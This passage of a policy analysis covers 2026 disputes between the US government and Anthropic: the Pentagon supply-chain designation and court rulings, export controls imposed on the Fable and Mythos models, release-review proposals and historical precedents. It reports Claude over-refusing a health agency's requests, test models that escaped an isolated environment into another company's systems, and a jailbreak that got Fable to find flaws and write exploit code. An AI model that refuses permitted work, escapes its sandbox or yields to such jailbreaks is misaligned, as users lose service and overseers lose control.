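The government's account of the danger also changed. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter it in the middle of a military operation. The government did not challenge Anthropic's evidence that it could not do this, and by the summer government lawyers had dropped the claim and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version. But the Pentagon tests every version before installing it and decides when to install it. Lin observed that many defence software suppliers could also secretly tamper with future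 versions of their products.

She also found that officials had skipped safeguards. The record contained no discussion of milder measures, such as choosing another supplier. The Pentagon's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating the contract, had written it instead.

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She cited the announcements, in which Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and the memorandum's complaints about Anthropic's conduct in the press. She also held that officials should have given the company a chance to respond before acting. The ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude in the ordinary way.

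In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is real and explains why the Pentagon would want another supplier, but it doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude.

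### Why the Washington court ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had signalled its view in April, when it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic and only Thayer's supported the government, according to the opening pages of the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

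Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Rao joined. He found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his main worry, the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. He reasoned that balancing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's job. On free speech, the majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of anything the company said, according to the headline of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

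Katsas's worry has some basis. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its requests because the agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested malice. But a model that refuses too much is a faulty product, and a law about sabotage covers it only if read broadly. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points when Congress's words described a different kind of threat.

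Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that it did, but this is almost certainly a mistake for "did not", since the majority had upheld the designation. She had scathingly criticised Hegseth's decision at the argument in May.

The two rulings conflict mainly over the government's motive. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which were far harder to defend than a decision to keep Claude out of military systems. The 2018 law is also broader, since it does not require an adversary. But both courts read largely the same memorandum by Michael, and Lin saw retaliation for speech where Katsas saw an ordinary dispute over terms. Lin's reading fits the order of events better. The restrictions had been in place for two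 years before anyone at the Pentagon called them a security risk, and by then the dispute had reached the newspapers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has overturned rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by the second half of November.

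### What the Pentagon gained and what Anthropic lost

As of November 2026, Anthropic still refused to allow the two uses and had spent eight months in court rather than accept the Pentagon's terms.

The Pentagon had more success with Anthropic's competitors. According to press reports, xAI had accepted "all lawful use" for classified systems before the deadline. OpenAI announced a deal on the evening of 27 February, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The contract let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards were "safety theater". The two companies probably differed over who would decide doubtful cases. OpenAI's limits relied on existing law and Pentagon policy, which the government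 can change.

The designation did not cause either deal, since both companies had negotiated their terms before Hegseth signed it. His threat of 24 February might have sped up OpenAI's negotiations. The designation's effect on companies that have not yet negotiated is less clear. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared the same treatment, and CCIA warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling left contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk.

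Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50% to 100% and cost it several billion dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers asked what the dispute meant for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Lin's March order stopped the broadest measures after a month. The Pentagon agreement was worth far less than the company had agreed to pay SpaceX for computing power. In November Anthropic went public, and its value reached about $1.75 trillion on the first day of trading, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

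Anthropic might have grown even faster without the dispute, but the government was too small a customer to make it give in by refusing to buy. The ban on contractors doing business with the company could have made it give in, but officials had no legal power to impose it.

Civilian agencies obeyed Trump within days. The Treasury, the State Department and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use it. Lin's order in March let agencies return to Claude but did not require them to. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. After the ruling, Anthropic remained shut out of Pentagon contracts but could work with the rest of the government, and defence contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

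Even the Pentagon did not exclude Anthropic completely. On 7 April the company announced that it would make Mythos, a new model, available for defensive cybersecurity. Press reports cited by Lin said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it. On 17 April, six weeks after the government labelled the company a security risk, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together.

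If Hegseth had simply let the negotiations fail, the Pentagon would have moved to OpenAI, xAI and Google over about six months, with Anthropic's help. Apart from whatever fear the designation created, it is hard to name anything the Pentagon gained from it that it would not have gained from an ordinary change of supplier.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon had let a company leave a military AI project before. In 2017 it started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology under a contract worth at least $9 million. When Google's employees found out in early 2018, more than 3,000 signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year, and it published principles that ruled out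 AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

Officials were annoyed, but they did not blacklist Google. They had little need to, because the contract was small, Google finished the work it had promised, and other companies took over, including the data analysis firm Palantir. Palantir later became one of the partners through which the Pentagon used Claude. Google's withdrawal delayed the Pentagon somewhat but did not stop Maven.

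In 2018 Google's staff raised the objection and had to persuade their own executives, whereas in 2026 Anthropic's chief executive raised it himself. He wanted to keep the contract but refuse two uses of the product. That is harder for a military customer to accept than a supplier's withdrawal, because the customer's systems remain subject to the supplier's rules. By 2026 the Pentagon also depended on Claude in a way that it had never depended on Google's image software.

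Google's refusal did not last. In February 2025, while competitors were winning defence work, the company removed the passage on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles without a government order. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, the platform at the centre of its dispute with Anthropic, with Google's Gemini as its first model.

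## Government control over the release of AI models since June 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the Pentagon could use a model it had already installed. Other officials were more worried about what everybody else might do with such models. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that a preview of Mythos had, on its own, found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Defenders can use such a model to find and repair flaws, and attackers can use it to break in. With Biden's reporting order gone, no federal rule required a developer to show the government a model like this before selling it.

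### The executive order of 2 June

Trump planned to sign an order on the subject in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it." Technology executives had reportedly objected, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The draft would have asked developers to submit their most capable models up to 90 days before release, which companies said would slow them down. The final version cut this to 30 days, which EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* describes as the most significant change.

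Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up:

- a classified test of how good a model is at hacking, with the director of the NSA deciding how good it must be to count as a "covered frontier model"
- a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" to receive it early

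The 30 days end when a model is released to trusted partners, a group the order expects to include operators of critical infrastructure. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days.

Under section 3(c), nothing in this part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security, an online law journal, pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, on the forum LessWrong, argued that the order amounted to compulsory licensing anyway. That looked like an exaggeration when the government had only asked agencies to design a voluntary process.

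The order also gave no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on AI and Cybersecurity*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps if major developers declined to take part. The test covers only hacking, whereas Biden's order had also singled out biological models.

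### The export order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that nobody had objected.

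Most of what is known about the next three days comes from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). All times are Eastern.

- **Thursday 11 June, evening.** Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable, meaning to get round its safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning.
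- **Friday 12 June, morning.** Senior officials, among them the White House chief of staff and the Treasury Secretary, met to discuss the model. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw it.
- **1 p.m.** By an Anthropic source's account, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, and did not say what the threat was.
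- **5:21 p.m.** Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, putting both models under export control.
- **About 10 p.m.** Users lost access.

Amazon's role is odd because it owns a stake in Anthropic. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security and that it keeps those conversations private. Politico's source said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback, which would make its action look less like an attack on Anthropic. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, would not confirm to a House committee that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said of the letter, according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that the department's AI testing centre was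 responsible for such evaluations. Any evaluation of Amazon's finding must have been quick, because officials heard about it on Thursday evening and issued their ultimatum at lunchtime on Friday.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The department normally controls an export by publishing a rule that applies to everybody, but an "is informed" letter lets it privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler said the letters did not need the sign-off from other departments that a licence application gets, and that this one had not gone through an interagency review.

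The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, and it threatened civil and criminal penalties (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026, reprinted from Bloomberg). Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). But the restriction also covered civilians and officials from allied countries such as Canada and Britain, as well as Anthropic's own foreign engineers in San Francisco.

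The letter applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. US citizens and permanent residents could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to tell a customer's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. As a result, Americans lost access for nearly three weeks, although export law gives the Commerce Department no power to stop them using an American product at home.

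### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side. He said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model (quoted by Rozenshtein). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

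Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which security staff do every day. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published at the end of the month, Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Every model tested, including Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration.

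Anthropic was evaluating its own product, but the government has not published a comparable test. The company also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report. On the public evidence, the finding was minor.

Officials could reasonably have concluded that if outsiders had got past the safeguards at all within two days, a worse failure might follow. Anthropic describes the model underneath Fable as better at exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people, and the company had said that somebody would probably find a broad jailbreak eventually. But the same argument applies to every powerful model, since none has perfect safeguards. Anthropic said that applying this standard to everybody would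 essentially halt new releases. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as capable as Mythos, so no other company faced the same treatment at the time.

The Commerce Department negotiated every day after the letter and lifted the controls within three weeks. A wish to punish Anthropic again would be a weak explanation for that, although the company was feuding with the Pentagon and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter.

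### How Anthropic got its models back

Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, stayed out of them, which reduced the friction (Fortune, 2026).

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that he would allow "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence, as Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The list of partners covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable remained restricted until 30 June, when the department lifted the restrictions on both models. Customers could use Fable again on 1 July.

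By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked programmers' harmless requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside official testers, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and set aside a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.

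Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools don't, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would have scored very low on the first measure.

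The government wanted Fable fixed or off the market, and it got both. Anthropic would probably have trained a similar classifier without government intervention, while keeping the model on sale, since patching jailbreaks is routine work. The promised cooperation also partly continued existing practice. Anthropic had been letting officials test its models for nearly two years, and government testers had examined Fable's safeguards before release. Officials gained more from having every other developer see what happened.

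### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a licence where goods or technology might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. The department had never before used either to impose a worldwide ban covering every foreigner.

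The harder problem is identifying what is exported when a customer abroad uses a model, since the customer receives only an answer and the model's weights stay on a server in the United States. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, under a 2016 rule, potential access to a technology does not count as receiving it. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program that they can run, but whose source code they cannot read, is not a deemed export either.

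Commerce could respond that a determined customer can extract much of a model through distillation, which means sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the export rules have never treated a finished program as source code, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

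Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, so if a model writes working attack code for a foreigner, that answer might be an export. This would support controls on dangerous answers, but it would support a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. The letter did not rely on this theory either, since it restricted the models themselves.

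The House evidently thought the department lacked this power, since it had passed the Remote Access Security Act five months earlier to grant it.

No court has settled whether the controls are legal. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. A company that faces similar controls in the future might have a good case, but it would have to keep its best model off the market while a judge considered the case. The arrangement depends on companies preferring cooperation to a lawsuit, as Hoover's control of radio wavelengths did.

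### OpenAI's limited release and the unpublished framework

On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had planned an open launch but changed it at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe this sort of process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

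OpenAI waited even though no published order or law required it to. This is the best evidence for what critics call de facto licensing, a release process that is voluntary on paper but that companies treat as requiring government approval. Officials encouraged companies to see it that way. One told Axios in June that any model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration. In July, Representative Ami Bera of California asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

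The framework that the June order called for was reportedly ready in early August, but the administration did not publish it. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who had a copy of it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain, because its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable before release.

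Conner makes the fullest case against the system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank critical of the administration. Conner nevertheless concedes that another government might also have acted against Mythos. The main objection is secrecy. A president could pick the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner and leave out the Democratic one before an election, or hold back a company's model while a rival's went on sale, and nobody outside would find out. There is no evidence that either has happened. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests an easy improvement, which is to keep the hacking tests secret but publish the level of computing or capability at which review begins.

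Some AI executives who had backed Trump's promise to deregulate told Politico that the crackdown was worse than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*). Their complaint had some basis, since Biden's order made companies file reports but never delayed a release.

Still, "licensing" describes how officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI in June and July better than it describes a settled system. OpenAI's wait lasted 12 days. Nobody has reported an outright refusal, and there is much less public evidence about how officials have dealt with Google, Meta or xAI.

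### Allies, open weights and models still in testing

Foreign customers lost access to Fable and Mythos overnight, with no contractual remedy. Some allied governments had been relying on Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes the awkward timing. On 5 June, Trump had signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to ensure that no company could switch off an AI system the military depended on. A week later, his administration made Anthropic cut off a system that some allied governments depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country relying on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight".

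Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey think few countries can afford to train a leading model of their own. They recommend that countries negotiate guarantees of access, run models on domestic computers, and keep a reserve of open-weight models, which anybody can download and Washington cannot withdraw after release.

Open-weight alternatives to closed models are improving. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a very large model that Moonshot released in July with a promise to publish its weights. It completed an attack on a simulated company network from start to finish in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. It did much worse on the hardest tasks. Given 41 recent flaws in a widely used piece of browser software, it never gained full control, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of them. American officials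 can therefore still delay foreigners' access to the most dangerous abilities, but not to everything that alarmed them in Fable.

Controls on release also miss what happens earlier. In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with reduced safeguards had escaped an environment it thought was isolated and entered the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were not on sale, so a 30-day review before release would have come too late to prevent this, and it isn't clear that officials would have learned of the tests beforehand.

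### The task force and the threat of more controls

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission among its leaders (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). He said it would coordinate the government's work on AI and consult companies, consumer groups and religious organisations. He did not say what powers it would have (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

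Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, became a vice chair responsible for relations with the developers and their incident reporting. After the force's first full meeting, he told the news site The Information that export controls were an appropriate way to keep companies in line, and cited past limits on encryption exports as a precedent. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, he said that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model. Other accounts suggest it took slightly longer, since the 90-minute deadline expired at about 2:30 p.m. and the letter arrived nearly three hours later.

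In June, officials presented the controls as a response to one dangerous flaw. Michael instead described them as a general remedy for companies that don't cooperate, and he did not say what cooperation would involve. His threat rests on the same untested reading of export law, but a company deciding whether to delay a launch by two weeks is unlikely to want to test it.

### Proposals for a law

On 10 June, two days before the letter, Amodei published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of frontier models. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that failed, with protection against political favouritism. Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, wrote that "one reaps what one sows" after the government blocked Amodei's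 own model.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a government power to block risky training as well as release, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build its successor. He opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that the regulated firms write for their own benefit. Michael had voiced a similar suspicion in October about companies that ask the government to stop them so that rivals do not get ahead. Rich companies can meet testing rules more easily, but a compulsory wait would most hurt whichever company was ahead, which in 2026 has often been Anthropic.

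Members of Congress have introduced or drafted several narrower measures:

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing of frontier models.
- The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents reported to it.
- The Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act deal with the government's power to restrict a model, and the Center for American Progress regards both as early attempts.

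None appears to have become law. Members of both parties share the complaint behind them but disagree about the remedy. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinise the bureau's policies instead of paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

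### Buying or seizing an AI company

Owning an AI developer would let a government direct it without sending it letters. The Trump administration has been willing to buy into private companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using money Congress had already set aside for subsidies. But it agreed to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so the shares gave it little formal control.

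A 10% stake in Anthropic would cost $175 billion at the company's first-day market value, nearly twenty times what the government put into Intel. Buying the whole company would cost more than the Pentagon spends in a year.

Seizure would still cost the government money, because the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay fair value for property it takes. The government would also need a law authorizing the seizure. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. The Defense Production Act once allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

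If the government bought Anthropic, it might not get much for its money. Anthropic rents much of its computing power from Amazon, Google and SpaceX, and its researchers could resign. The government would own the existing model weights, but they would lose most of their value within a year or so, and somebody would have to keep training better ones.

Some writers use the term soft nationalization for growing government control over private firms without a transfer of ownership. This costs the government much less than buying the firms. With a letter and two weeks of meetings, it got early access to Anthropic's future models, help from the company's staff and some of its computing power. Owning shares might make officials less willing to use such a letter, because the government would lose money whenever it took a product off the market.

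### Europe and California

The European Union and California have put their powers over AI developers into statutes.

| | EU AI Act | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them since August 2026 | Since January 2026 |
| Models covered | Strictest duties generally begin at 10²⁵ training operations | More than 10²⁶ operations, with the strictest duties for companies earning over $500 million a year |
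| Main duties | Test for serious risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety plan and follow it, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, the Commission can restrict or recall it in the EU | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million for each violation |

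Neither law requires a developer to get approval before release. The Commission can order a recall, but the company could see the reasons and challenge them in the EU's courts. A recall would apply only in Europe, whereas Lutnick's letter cut off everyone's access to Fable.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and it works slowly. It issued its first fine under another technology law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2025, two years after opening the case against X. Meanwhile, it relies on a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show they are complying. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused.

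California's law relies mostly on companies' fear of embarrassment, since a $1 million fine is trivial for a company worth a trillion dollars. The first public dispute over the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Because the law requires companies to follow the plans they publish, outsiders can check a company's conduct against its plan, which nobody can yet do under the federal framework. The state may have to defend its law in court, because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

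## How well the earlier cases predict government power over AI developers

The US government first ordered an AI developer to restrict a model six months ago, and Europe and California have barely begun to enforce their laws, so nobody can yet judge these efforts by results. Most of the older attempts are over, and comparing them shows what advantages officials had when they succeeded and whether they have the same ones with AI.

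### Twenty-two attempts compared

The table scores each attempt on five features, worded so that a yes always helps the government:

- Chokepoint: there was one that officials could reach, even if it was a handful of suppliers instead of a single one.
- Law in time: officials held a legal power that fitted their aim before companies and customers had settled into other arrangements.
- Main buyer: the government bought a large share of what the companies sold.
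- No foreign substitute: customers could not easily turn to a supplier or design abroad.
- Agreement: the agencies, the legislature and the head of government mostly wanted the same thing.

| Attempt | Chokepoint | Law in time | Main buyer | No foreign substitute | Agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post Office keeps the telegraph, 1844–47 | Partly | No | No | Yes | No | Failure |
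| Navy owns coastal radio, 1916–20 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Failure |
| Navy blocks the alternator sale, 1919 | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partial |
| Hoover's radio licences, 1921–26 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partial |
| US Radio Act, 1927–34 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partial |
| British broadcasting licence, 1922–27 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Success |
| Comsat, 1962–73 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Success |
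| Sale of Landsat, 1984–92 | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Failure |
| Ikonos pictures of Afghanistan, 2001 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Success |
| Satellite export controls, 1999–2014 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Partial |
| Clipper chip, 1993–96 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Failure |
| Encryption export limits, 1992–2000 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partial |
| US wiretap law, 1994 | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Success |
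| FBI order to Apple, 2016 | Yes | No | No | Partly | No | Failure |
| British notices to Apple, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Partial |
| EU scanning of encrypted messages, 2022–26 | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | Failure so far |
| Pentagon cloud contract, 2018–22 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partial |
| French clouds and Gaia-X, from 2012 | No | No | No | No | Partly | Failure |
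| CLOUD Act, 2018 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Success |
| Identity checks on cloud customers, from 2021 | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Failure so far |
| Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Partial |
| Speed limit on Starshield, October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Success |

The earlier cases don't include Australia's 2018 access law, because the public record doesn't show what it changed, or SpaceX's exclusion of Russian terminals, because the company wanted it too.

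All six successes had a chokepoint and at least part of the legal power officials needed. Only one other attempt, Britain's notices to Apple, had both. Five attempts had a chokepoint but no suitable law, and none fully succeeded. Without a clear chokepoint, officials failed seven times out of ten and never got everything they wanted.

The government never succeeded where customers could easily turn to foreign suppliers. The Post Office and the Navy faced little foreign competition but still failed, because Congress would not support them. Agreement among officials mattered almost as much as a chokepoint did, and officials did not fully agree in any of the eight failures.

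Being the main buyer helped the government less than one might expect. It was not the main buyer in four of the six successes, and the Landsat effort failed even though the government had both a law and the largest stake in the product. Purchases worked best when officials wanted less of something, as with the Ikonos pictures and the Starshield speed limit.

Two other cases don't fit the pattern. The Navy had no power to stop General Electric from selling its alternators, but it persuaded the company not to by appealing to patriotism and invoking the president's name. OpenAI's delayed release of GPT-5.6 looks rather similar, since no published order required it. Britain had nearly every advantage over Apple but got only part of what it wanted, because Apple could withdraw one feature from one country and the US government objected to the rest.

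These scores deserve some suspicion because anyone who scores old cases already knows how they ended, which makes a neat pattern easier to find. The least certain score is the "partly" for the CLOUD Act. Congress passed it after most customers had already moved to the cloud, and it scores "partly" only because a 1986 warrant law already covered some of the same issues. If it were scored "no", there would be one success in which the government did not have legal power in time. The features also overlap, since a legislature that agrees with the president is more likely to have passed a law.

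### What Leung and Vermeer drew from similar histories

Leung explains much of the same history through three actors. The state wants growth, military strength and protection from misuse, firms want profit, and researchers want to do research. At first the state pays for work that nobody can yet sell. Once products appear, private money takes over and companies gather the people and know-how. Later a few firms dominate, and an accident or misuse often sets off a wave of regulation. By then the state has lost its lead in money and skill, so its main remaining strength is making law.

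Leung tested the model on American aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. In all three, officials tried harder over time to stop firms spreading the technology abroad. Her prediction that the public would turn on firms for selling to the state held only for cryptography. She found that aerospace companies were less able to resist the government than the model implied, because they depended on its contracts.

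The three histories are a weaker test of Leung's model than they seem, because she says she refined it in response to them. AI is a fairer test because she finished the work in 2019. She predicted that AI firms would come under more pressure to serve national defence, that some would face protests while others sold willingly, and that researchers would lose political influence. She also expected officials to use tools such as export controls, according to her research summary. Her predictions have done well. The Pentagon pressed Anthropic, while xAI and OpenAI accepted its terms, and Google dropped the principles its staff had won in 2018.

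The model assumes that firms pursue profit, which makes it hard to explain why a chief executive would risk billions of dollars over two contract terms. It also treats the state as a single actor, but in 2026 the Pentagon was calling Anthropic a security risk while one of its own agencies, the NSA, was reportedly deploying the company's newest AI model.

Vermeer, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He asked how dangerous each was, whether it had both military and civilian uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether it relied on physical things that officials could control.

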